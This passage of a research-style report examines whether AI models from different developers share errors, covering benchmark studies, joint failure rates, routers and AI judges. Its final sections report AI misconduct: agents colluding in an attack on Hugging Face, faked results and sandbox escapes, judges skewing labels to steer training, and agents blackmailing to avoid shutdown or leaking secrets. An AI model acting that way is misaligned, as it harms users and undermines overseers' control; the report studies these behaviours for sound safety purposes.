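| Two average models from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
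| Added if they come from the same company | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 (not significant) |
| Added if they have the same architecture | 0.076 | no data | no data |
| Added if both are more accurate | 0.050 | 0.136 | 0.086 |

On HELM, accuracy matters much more than a shared company for whether two models make the same mistakes. When both models are wrong, two accurate models from different companies give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with about 62% for two average models from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company and architecture together add more to agreement than accuracy does. Many models there are adaptations of others, so models with the same architecture may also share much of their training.

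These figures suggest that a rule based on the number of companies might achieve little. If a buyer replaced its second model with an equally accurate one from another company, agreement between its two models would fall by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. These are averages, and a buyer could do better by choosing a particular pair. But buyers tend to want accurate models, and those were the most alike.

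### A simulated hiring market

Kim and colleagues simulated how this similarity could affect job applicants. Each simulated firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere.

If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%. Only 0.3% (0.75^20) would have been rejected by every firm if each had ranked applicants at random. The actual figure of 20% means that applicants had about as many chances as five or six independent firms would have given them. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate.

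Exclusion was somewhat higher when all firms used models from one company, or when each used a company's latest model, than when firms chose models at random. These differences were small compared with the effect of all firms using a single model, so in this market, using several models mattered much more than whether they came from different companies.

The results changed when jobs were limited. In a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, successful applicants got employers they liked better when all firms shared a model, because the same people received many offers and could choose. But sending 30 applications instead of one only roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all firms shared a model, compared with about a sevenfold increase when firms ranked applicants at random. Among the markets that used models, firms hired the best applicants when they used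 the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate.

### Newer models and other tasks

The models Kim and colleagues studied date from 2024 or earlier, and two of their three datasets are exam-style tests. Later work covers newer models and other kinds of questions.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, but the prompts did not include them. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The correlation barely changed when Spiro excluded questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

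This figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two people who know nothing about the events each toss a coin to choose between a forecast of 30% and one of 70%. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Better evidence of a common tendency is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

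*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested 15 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, on quantities that can only be estimated roughly. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from two different models. By the formula for the effective number of models, 30 different models would count as only 1.65 independent ones.

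All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which by itself makes their errors similar. But this trend explained only a small part of the similarity. After the researchers removed it, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. These were fairly small models, so the result may not apply to the leading ones.

The Colombian law test included larger and newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

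*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet, so the groups followed ability more than developer. This is partly unavoidable, because the comparison included correct answers. Opus and Gemini scored so highly that they must have agreed on the correct answer to at least 77% of the questions.

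*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines whether pairing models from different families prevents shared errors. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models from five families true and false claims, and used signals inside each model to infer whether it treated a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

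Pairing models from different families brought very little practical benefit. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the internal signals, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. As with separately written programs, a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its being different. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models are paired matters far more than whether they share a family.

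### Studies that found more variety

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, found almost no relationship between Claude's weak answers and Gemini's. They had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions by how closely each answer matched an expert's. The correlation between Claude's and Gemini's scores across the questions was only 0.12. The scores of the other eight models (ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Grok, Llama, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen) had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other.

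Buying both Claude and Gemini would be very useful if they failed this independently at work. But the ratings measured distance from one reference answer, and a correct answer can differ from that reference. The eight similar models averaged below 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, which seems too low for widely used models if the scale mainly captured mistakes. The result also fits poorly with Spiro's forecasts, where Claude's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.74, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

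Shopping advice varies a good deal between developers. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, on 215 shopping prompts. Only about 35% of the brands recommended by either model were recommended by both. When the researchers repeated a prompt with the same model, the overlap was 50% to 61%, so changing developers made more difference than asking again.

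Jack and colleagues, who work for the company Unusual, stress that the models' omissions were much more alike than their recommendations. For each brand that neither developer's model recommended, they recorded whether each model never found it, found it but didn't mention it, or mentioned it without recommending it. The two models matched in 95.1% of 7,763 cases, but chance would give 93.0% because in most cases neither model found the brand. In the 450 cases where at least one model found the brand, they matched only 14.9% of the time. The evidence for different recommendations is therefore stronger than the evidence for shared omissions. Different recommendations are useful to shoppers, but they don't show that the models make different mistakes, since a shopping question often has several good answers.

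In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested decisions more like those of banks and employers. They ran 50 open-source and commercial models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. They concluded that the models were similar, but that people were rarely rejected by all of them and left without recourse. A single model gave somewhat different predictions when the prompt changed, so two banks using the same model with different prompts could reach different decisions about some applicants.

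The evidence on whether models are becoming more alike is mixed too. Kim and colleagues inferred from the similarity of accurate models that errors converge as models improve. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared written responses from models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that newer models were more consistent with themselves but not more like one another. Current models tended to express similar content in different words. The paper measured the content and form of responses rather than errors, so its findings do not rule out converging errors.

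### How much agreement should one expect?

Judging whether models are too similar requires a baseline, the amount of agreement expected from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and found that the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. Nikhil Garg also worked on the original study.

Their main objection is that the usual baselines ignore question difficulty. Even independent models tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs. Suppose two models are each right on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of both. A baseline that uses only their overall scores of 70% predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions. The actual figure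 is 70.5%, even if the models err independently on each question.

Some wrong options can also be more tempting than others. If three-quarters of the models that fail a HELM question choose one wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two independent models that both fail it will choose the same wrong option 59% of the time, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found.

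Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates the probability that a model is right as

Φ(a × ability + d)

where Φ turns any number into a probability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method could also recognise tempting wrong answers. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared and some of it became slightly negative.

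This does not prove that the HELM models are independent. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so it counts a blind spot shared by every model in the sample as a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, but the similarity among them reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

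They reached no conclusion for HELM. On Hugging Face, they found two clusters of models, which matched developer and model family more closely than strength in particular subjects. They concluded that some monoculture exists there even after accounting for difficulty.

The right baseline depends partly on the purpose. It makes no difference to a freelancer whom two banks wrongly refuse whether her case was inherently hard or the models shared a flaw, so a regulator should use the raw overlap in errors to predict how often this will happen. But the regulator needs to know how much of that overlap comes from the models themselves to judge whether a different developer would help.

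Wrong answer keys can also make models appear to share errors, especially accurate models. If the key is wrong, two models that give the true answer count as making the same error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that creators of new benchmarks often copy questions from older benchmarks, along with the mistakes in them.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions and the answer key is wrong on 30 of them. Two equally accurate models err independently, choosing at random among the wrong options. If each knows the true answer to 60% of the questions, they give the same answer on about 36% of those where both are marked wrong. If each knows 90%, the figure is about 73%, because they make so few real errors that the 30 questions with wrong keys make up most of the cases where both are marked wrong. Higher accuracy could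 therefore increase measured agreement even if models never shared a real mistake. The rough-estimate study checked for this and found that suspect answers were not the main source of the overlap.

Guessing habits also complicate comparisons of models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) analysed 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Testers can detect such habits by rotating the options, since a model with a real misconception should choose the same wrong answer whichever letter it is assigned.

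### Where the similarity comes from

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that decision-makers' systems will more often all fail the same people if they are built from the same components, such as training data or an underlying model. To measure these shared failures, they divided the actual share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 1%, so an actual share of 3% gives a ratio of 3.

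Bommasani and colleagues trained systems to predict employment, income and health insurance from US census data, using either the same sample of people for every system or a separate sample for each. Accuracy was nearly identical, but sharing a sample generally increased the number of people whom every system misclassified. Comparing racial groups showed little of this effect because group averages hid the individuals affected.

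Sharing an underlying model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to recognise earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities. To their surprise, systems trained from scratch failed together more than those adapted from a shared model called CLIP. They suggested that the systems trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the small photo collection, while CLIP had also learned from a much larger set of images. Banning a shared model could therefore increase shared failures if developers trained their own models on the same narrow data instead.

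The most obvious thing developers share is training text from the web. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that training text often contains factual errors, which models can repeat, although later training removes some of them. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models, including Claude, answered questions about 300 writing systems and erred in nearly the same directions, which the study attributes to their training text. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases by topic before ChatGPT's release closely resembled the models' biases. This suggests that the models learned them from people, but the comparison covered only five topics.

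*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) varied the training data to see whether the errors changed, which none of the studies above did. It found that models from the same base had very similar weaknesses to prompts that bypass safety rules. Separately trained models were only slightly more alike if they shared a training recipe. Using a different base model may therefore matter more than modest changes to the data.

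Developers also train models on other models' answers. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) looked for signs of this by trying to trick models into giving inconsistent accounts of their identity and by comparing their responses. Most of the models it tested showed strong signs, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. But similar responses can have other causes, so they are weak evidence of copying. Training on answers from several models may not restore much variety, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models from different developers often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions.

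Similar methods could contribute too. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several that other researchers have proposed: most language models use the transformer architecture, learn by predicting the next word, and then go through similar fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues' result for shared architecture fits this, but it could also come from other things that related models share. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* traced some conventions of form to the fine-tuning stage, when models learn from example answers.

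Developers aim for high scores on the same benchmarks, which can lead their models to make the same mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks* found that some models agreed with wrong answer keys unusually often, possibly because they had seen the questions in training or because their developers had tuned them too closely to the test. Two models that learned the same wrong answer this way would share an error that they might not have learned from ordinary text. Researchers have not measured how much this contributes to shared errors in everyday use.

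Finally, some questions are hard for every model. Several of the hardest Colombian law questions referred to a document the models did not have or a ruling too recent to be in their training data. Information can also be missing in ordinary work, for example when a freelancer's payslips cover only two slow months.

### Which causes a diversity rule could reach

A rule requiring models from two developers addresses these causes only indirectly. A more specific rule could target some of them, but no one has tested such a rule, so the effects in this table are rough estimates.

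| Cause | What a rule could require | Likely effect on shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The same underlying model | Different base models | Often large |
| Training on another model's answers | Disclosure, or a second model without such training | Uncertain |
| Common web data | Substantially different training data | Probably small if the data differ only a little |
| Similar methods | A different type of model | Possibly large, but perhaps less accurate |
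| Shared benchmarks | Testing on unpublished questions | Indirect |
| Questions hard for everyone | Better information or human review | None from changing developers |

Requiring different base models is the most practical of these. It would catch suppliers that resell the same model or adapt the same open-weight model. Regulators could check compliance fairly easily if suppliers had to name the model behind each product. But the rule would have allowed text-unicorn and Palmyra to be used together if their makers had trained them separately, however similar their answers were.

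A rule about training data would be much harder to write, because two developers could use different copies of the web, filter them differently and still produce models that repeat the same misconceptions. Disclosure might help a buyer find a model with truly different sources. One example is a model trained largely on a bank's own records of repaid loans, although those records leave out the people the bank refused.

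When a question is hard for everyone, more information can correct mistakes that adding developers cannot. A bank could ask the freelancer for a full-year tax return, or send her application to a loan officer who can call her. Either might correct the mistake even if every bank kept using the same model.

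## How often do all models fail together?

Most of these studies compare models two at a time. But a freelancer who applies to five banks, or a bank that buys from four developers, depends on how the whole group behaves. The joint failure rate measures this as the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. Chen (2026) measured it in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* for up to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models.

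### The ceiling on combining models

An organisation that uses several models has to settle on one answer to each question. It can take a majority vote, or use a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. It can also ask a cheap model first and fall back on a stronger one when the first model's answer seems uncertain. Each of these methods returns one of the models' own answers, so if every model is wrong on a question, the final answer is wrong too. The accuracy of these methods therefore cannot exceed 1 minus the joint failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

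A perfect chooser, which finds a right answer whenever at least one model has it, would reach this ceiling. Its gain over using the best single model for everything would be

error rate of the best model − joint failure rate

Suppose a bank's best model misjudges 100 of 1,000 applications, and all its other models also misjudge 60 of those 100. Choosing among the models can then correct at most 40 of the best model's mistakes. Adding another model can reduce the share of applications that every model misjudges, but never increase it.

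The ceiling does not apply if the final answer can be one that no model gave. A loan officer can overrule all the models, and the average of two income estimates may be right when one is too high and the other too low. Another model can also read the answers and write a new one, and *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trained a model to do this. But *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) found that when all the proposed answers were wrong, a model that read them did worse than one that solved the problem from scratch.

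### Why comparing pairs is not enough

Error rates and correlation determine how often two models fail together, as in the earlier example of two loan products, but they do not determine how often three or more models all fail together. Chen proves this with a small example, presented here as two groups of three models that answer four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong in the first group | Models that are wrong in the second group |
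|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |
| **Joint failure rate** | **0%** | **25%** |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them. Independent errors would give the same rate (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so every pairwise correlation is 0 and the effective number of models is 3 in both groups. A regulator who compared the models only in pairs could not tell the groups apart.

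As in the earlier example of three programs that vote, the majority can often be wrong even when all the models rarely fail together. The majority is right on 25% of the questions in the first group and 75% in the second.

### Seventeen mathematics problems

Chen's largest test used 330 competition mathematics problems that all 67 models had answered. Every model failed the same 17, for a joint failure rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Any smaller group drawn from these models would also fail all 17.

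To test whether pairwise correlations could have predicted the joint failure rate, Chen used a standard statistical model, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also applies to groups of language models. In this statistical model, each language model has a hidden score on each question and answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. Chen set the correlations between scores to match how often pairs actually failed together. The predicted joint failure rate was 2.1% with the same correlation for every pair and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. The actual rate was about 2.5 times the first prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

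The size of the gap depends heavily on which correlation is used. The average correlation was 0.78 between the hidden scores but only 0.53 between the right-or-wrong marks. Using 0.53 by mistake gives a prediction of 0.16%, which makes the gap look 32-fold. Chen acknowledges making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

Chen's explanation for the remaining gap is that some questions defeat every model at once. Suppose 5% of questions do so, and each model independently fails 20% of the others. The joint failure rate is then

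0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^m

for m models. It is 24% for one model, 8.8% for two, 5.8% for three and just over 5% for five or more. The second supplier helps a great deal and the sixth hardly at all. The hidden-score method misses this floor and predicts that joint failures will keep falling towards zero as the group grows. In Chen's data, its predictions fell further below the actual rate as the number of models increased.

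The evidence for such a floor is still thin, because the difference between 2.1% and 5.2% is only about ten problems. Some of the 17 problems may also have wrong answer keys, which Chen does not report checking. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 152 cases from three benchmarks in which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. They found that the question, the answer key or the grader was at fault in 148 of them. If ten of Chen's 17 problems had such faults, the joint failure rate would be about 2.1%. The prediction would fall too, since faulty questions also raise the pairwise correlations.

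The best single model solved only 83.6% of the problems, and Chen left out models built for long reasoning. The strongest current models may therefore fail together less often on this test than the ones Chen tested.

### Code and science

Chen's programming test is less likely to contain faulty questions, because it includes only problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader. For the science test, Chen gave models graduate-level questions first with answer options and then without them, and the results show how much the form of a question matters.

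| Test | Models | Questions | Failed by every model | Joint failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to about 3%) |

The rates are not directly comparable, since smaller groups of models tend to fail together more often. In programming, all models failed together about 3.1 times as often as predicted (90% interval 1.5 to 6.2), but this estimate is based on only five problems.

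The free-response result depends on how strict the marking is. A panel of five language models marked the answers by majority vote. All 18 models would have failed together on only three questions (3.8%) if one judge's approval had been enough, and on 19 (24.1%) if Chen had required all five judges to approve.

Guessing helps explain why joint failures disappeared when the models had options to choose from, because one lucky guess is enough to prevent a joint failure. If 18 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75^18, or about 0.6%. The joint failure rate of 1.6% in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* may be too low for the same reason. A bank that wants a model to read incomes from payslips should therefore test it without offering possible answers.

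### Joint failures across suppliers

Buying from different companies does not seem to eliminate joint failures. Chen also tested 15 models from nine providers. All 15 failed on 3.3% of 480 fairly easy questions and 3.0% of 200 harder ones. These rates were higher than the pairwise correlations predicted, and a gap remained when Chen kept only one model per provider. But Chen gives no figure for that check, and the comparisons for this group used the correlation that exaggerates the gap. These results don't show how many joint failures a rule requiring different providers would prevent.

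Commercial services showed a similar pattern before the current generation of language models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three services for each of three tasks, from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. On one set of spoken commands, the services were wrong 22%, 26% and 47% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the commands, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. Across the study's eleven datasets, the joint failure rate was often about half the error rate of the best service.

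Toups and colleagues also followed the services from 2020 to 2022. When a service improved, on average only 10% of its improvement was on cases that both of the others had failed, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on. For instance, Amazon's service for judging the tone of a text corrected 303 mistakes on one dataset, each on a text that at least one rival had already judged correctly. As models become more accurate, people whom every service misjudges may therefore benefit less than the overall gains suggest.

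Newer models can also share very specific weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on elementary tasks, each in four versions. Fifteen models failed the same version of one spatial task, but failures on the other three versions were rare. The researchers chose tasks that some models failed, so this example doesn't indicate how common such weaknesses are. But a buyer that tested only the three easier versions would probably have missed the problem.

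### Why buyers fall short of the ceiling

In the mathematics test, a router that always picked a model with the right answer, when there was one, would have raised accuracy from the best model's 83.6% to 94.8%. Real routers gain far less because they must pick a model before it is clear which one is right.

Chen tested routers only on the group of 15 models. On the easier questions, a router that chose perfectly for each question would have gained 4.4 percentage points over the best single model. The most successful router achieved 9% of that gain, with an interval from −67% to 50%, so it may not have helped. Two others did worse than the best single model. Chen also asked GPT-5-mini to choose using a description of each model's strengths, and it chose the best single model every time.

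Larger comparisons of routers have also found small gains. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks, and even the best settings fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of a perfect chooser. Ten times more training data, together with larger and better-tuned routers, added only about 1.2 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn which models are good in general, which helps little when only a usually weaker model is right. In *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two leading routers picked a correct model for only about a quarter of the questions that at most three of 20 small models answered correctly.

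Some routers do help a little. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) tested routers with eight small models, and the best one achieved between 7.5% and 14.4% of the possible gain, depending on the benchmark.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than a single model. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models. On average, a majority vote was 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points less accurate on the harder ones, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

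Variety helped when the models were about equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The varied group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points, which could have been chance.

### What a buyer gains from a required mix

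Requiring a bank to keep several suppliers would not by itself make its decisions more accurate. If one model is clearly better than the others, the bank may do best to use it for everything and keep a second in reserve. If several are about equally good, combining them may help, provided they fail on different cases.

Like the benefits agency in the earlier example, the bank can do better if staff review the cases on which its models disagree. They would still miss every joint failure on yes-or-no decisions, because models that are all wrong give the same answer. On open questions such as an applicant's income, the models may all be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement would alert the staff.

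Counting joint failures normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by asking two models about a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as whether an income is above a certain amount and whether it is not. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whatever the income is. But the check misses errors by models that consistently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one.

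A bank cannot work out from benchmark results how often its own models will fail together. The people who write a benchmark decide how many hard questions it contains, but a bank's share of hard cases depends on its applicants, who may mostly have simple finances or may include many freelancers. Mathematics problems also have definite answers, while a bank may not learn for years whether a borrower repays. A test on the bank's own past cases would be more informative, but it would need to be large. As the multiple-choice result illustrates, a test of 130 cases with no joint failures cannot rule out a joint failure rate of almost 3%.

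The router results matter less to an applicant than to a bank. If banks use different models, she can apply to several without knowing which model will judge her correctly.

A second supplier also protects against an outage, however similar its model is. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language model services.

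## Do models from different developers share the same unwanted tendencies?

A mix of developers might prevent shared tendencies as well as shared mistakes on test questions. Models can share a tendency to flatter users, give high marks to similar models, or act against instructions. These tendencies matter more as companies use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, databases and program code.

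Every copy of a model has the same dispositions. If a bank's loan agent tends to hide its mistakes from auditors, the thousands of copies at other banks probably do too. The copies can in effect act as a single agent without communicating, because each responds the same way to similar situations. If they can communicate, they may also help each other. A mix of developers could help if another developer's agents refused to join in or alerted a human.

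In July 2026, agents from a single developer acted together. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other made contact, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already in contact when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents often helped their "peers" even when this did nothing for their own tasks.

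The Hugging Face attack involved more than one OpenAI model, so variety within a single developer's range did not prevent it. The incident can't show whether another developer's agents would have taken part. But other developers' agents have misbehaved too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misconduct by leading AI companies' agents, including faked results and escapes from test environments.

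### Models that judge other models

Companies increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another, which works badly if the two have the same flaws. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They measured similarity as

(actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

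The result is 0 for two models that agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 for two that always agree. For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly would give the same answer on about 81% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90% instead, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

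Nine judge models then marked 39 models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. The 39 models had also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, so their accuracy was known. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

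Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that the judge and the model it is marking make the same mistakes. Without an answer key, the judge will accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. The study can't distinguish this from a real preference. It also can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

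Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the smaller models scored only 79.2%. The gains were greater when the two models had been less alike.

Newer AI judges from different developers also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had judges choose the better of two responses to a prompt and compared their choices with reference labels. The average error correlation between leading models from different developers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

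These correlations barely changed when the researchers controlled for each comparison's difficulty, measured on a group of smaller open-weight models. But some of the apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, as when a benchmark's answer key is wrong. The study does not identify why the errors are correlated.

Pairing a leading judge with an open-weight one helps less than their low correlation of 0.07 would suggest, because the open-weight judges were much less accurate. On average, the leading judges were wrong on 11% of comparisons and the open-weight ones on 34%. These averages can be used to estimate roughly what each kind of second judge would add to a leading one.

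| Second judge | Share of the first judge's errors it would get right | Share of all comparisons on which only the second judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another developer | About 52% | About 6% |
| Open-weight model | About 57% | About 29% |

The open-weight judge would catch only slightly more errors, and staff who reviewed every disagreement would have far more false alarms. In the actual test, adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

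### A bias that varied by developer

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude models showed one judging bias far more often than other developers' models. The judge models read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. They labeled whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

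The prompt also told the judges that developers would use "non-compliant" examples to train future models not to behave this way. Five Claude judges then gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of their answers. The error rates were 14% for Kimi K2.6 (from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI), 12% for DeepSeek V4, 11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This experiment gives stronger evidence about causes than the other two judging studies because the researchers changed only one sentence. When they told the judges that "compliant" examples would be the ones used to discourage behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, so its labels evidently depended on how they would be used.

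A panel of Claude models checking a company's labels would mostly have agreed on the wrong label, while a GPT or Gemini judge would usually have disagreed with them. Using models from several developers may therefore help more against tendencies that come from one developer's training than against mistakes that all developers' models learn from similar data. However, Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, and did not look as hard for cases that might sway other developers' models.

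The Claude judges' error rates also fell sharply, to between 7% and 23%, when the prompt included an explicit instruction to count ethical refusals as non-compliance. Several of the judges often gave no label instead of a wrong one, which at least lets the company see that something is wrong.

### How often models misbehave

In 2025 Anthropic published a study in which 16 models from several developers acted as agents in fictional companies. Some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and models from across the industry took harmful actions.

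More recent models differ widely in the same kinds of scenario. *From 8B to Frontier*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports harmful actions in 0–1% of runs for recent GPT and Claude models. DeepSeek V3.2 used blackmail in 94% of runs, leaked secrets in 98% and took an action that would kill someone in 100%. The low rates might not carry over to other situations. A small Qwen model never used blackmail but leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

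*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten models in 35 new scenarios set in seven industries, with 25 runs of each. While doing routine office tasks, the agent came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or cut its access to data, and an opportunity to respond harmfully. Another model judged whether the agent took the opportunity, and its verdicts mostly matched a human expert's on a sample of 105 runs.

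| Developer | Share of runs with harmful conduct |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.2%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 7.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 4.2%; GPT-5.4: 12.5%; GPT-5.4 mini: 14.3%; GPT-5.4 nano: 18.5% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 33.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: 36.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 54.6%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 62.1% |

These differences are large enough for the choice of developer to matter, but so does the choice of model. GPT-5.4 nano misbehaved more than four times as often as GPT-5.5, so a company that moved to a cheaper model from the same developer could add considerable risk. Without the threat and the opportunity, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs.

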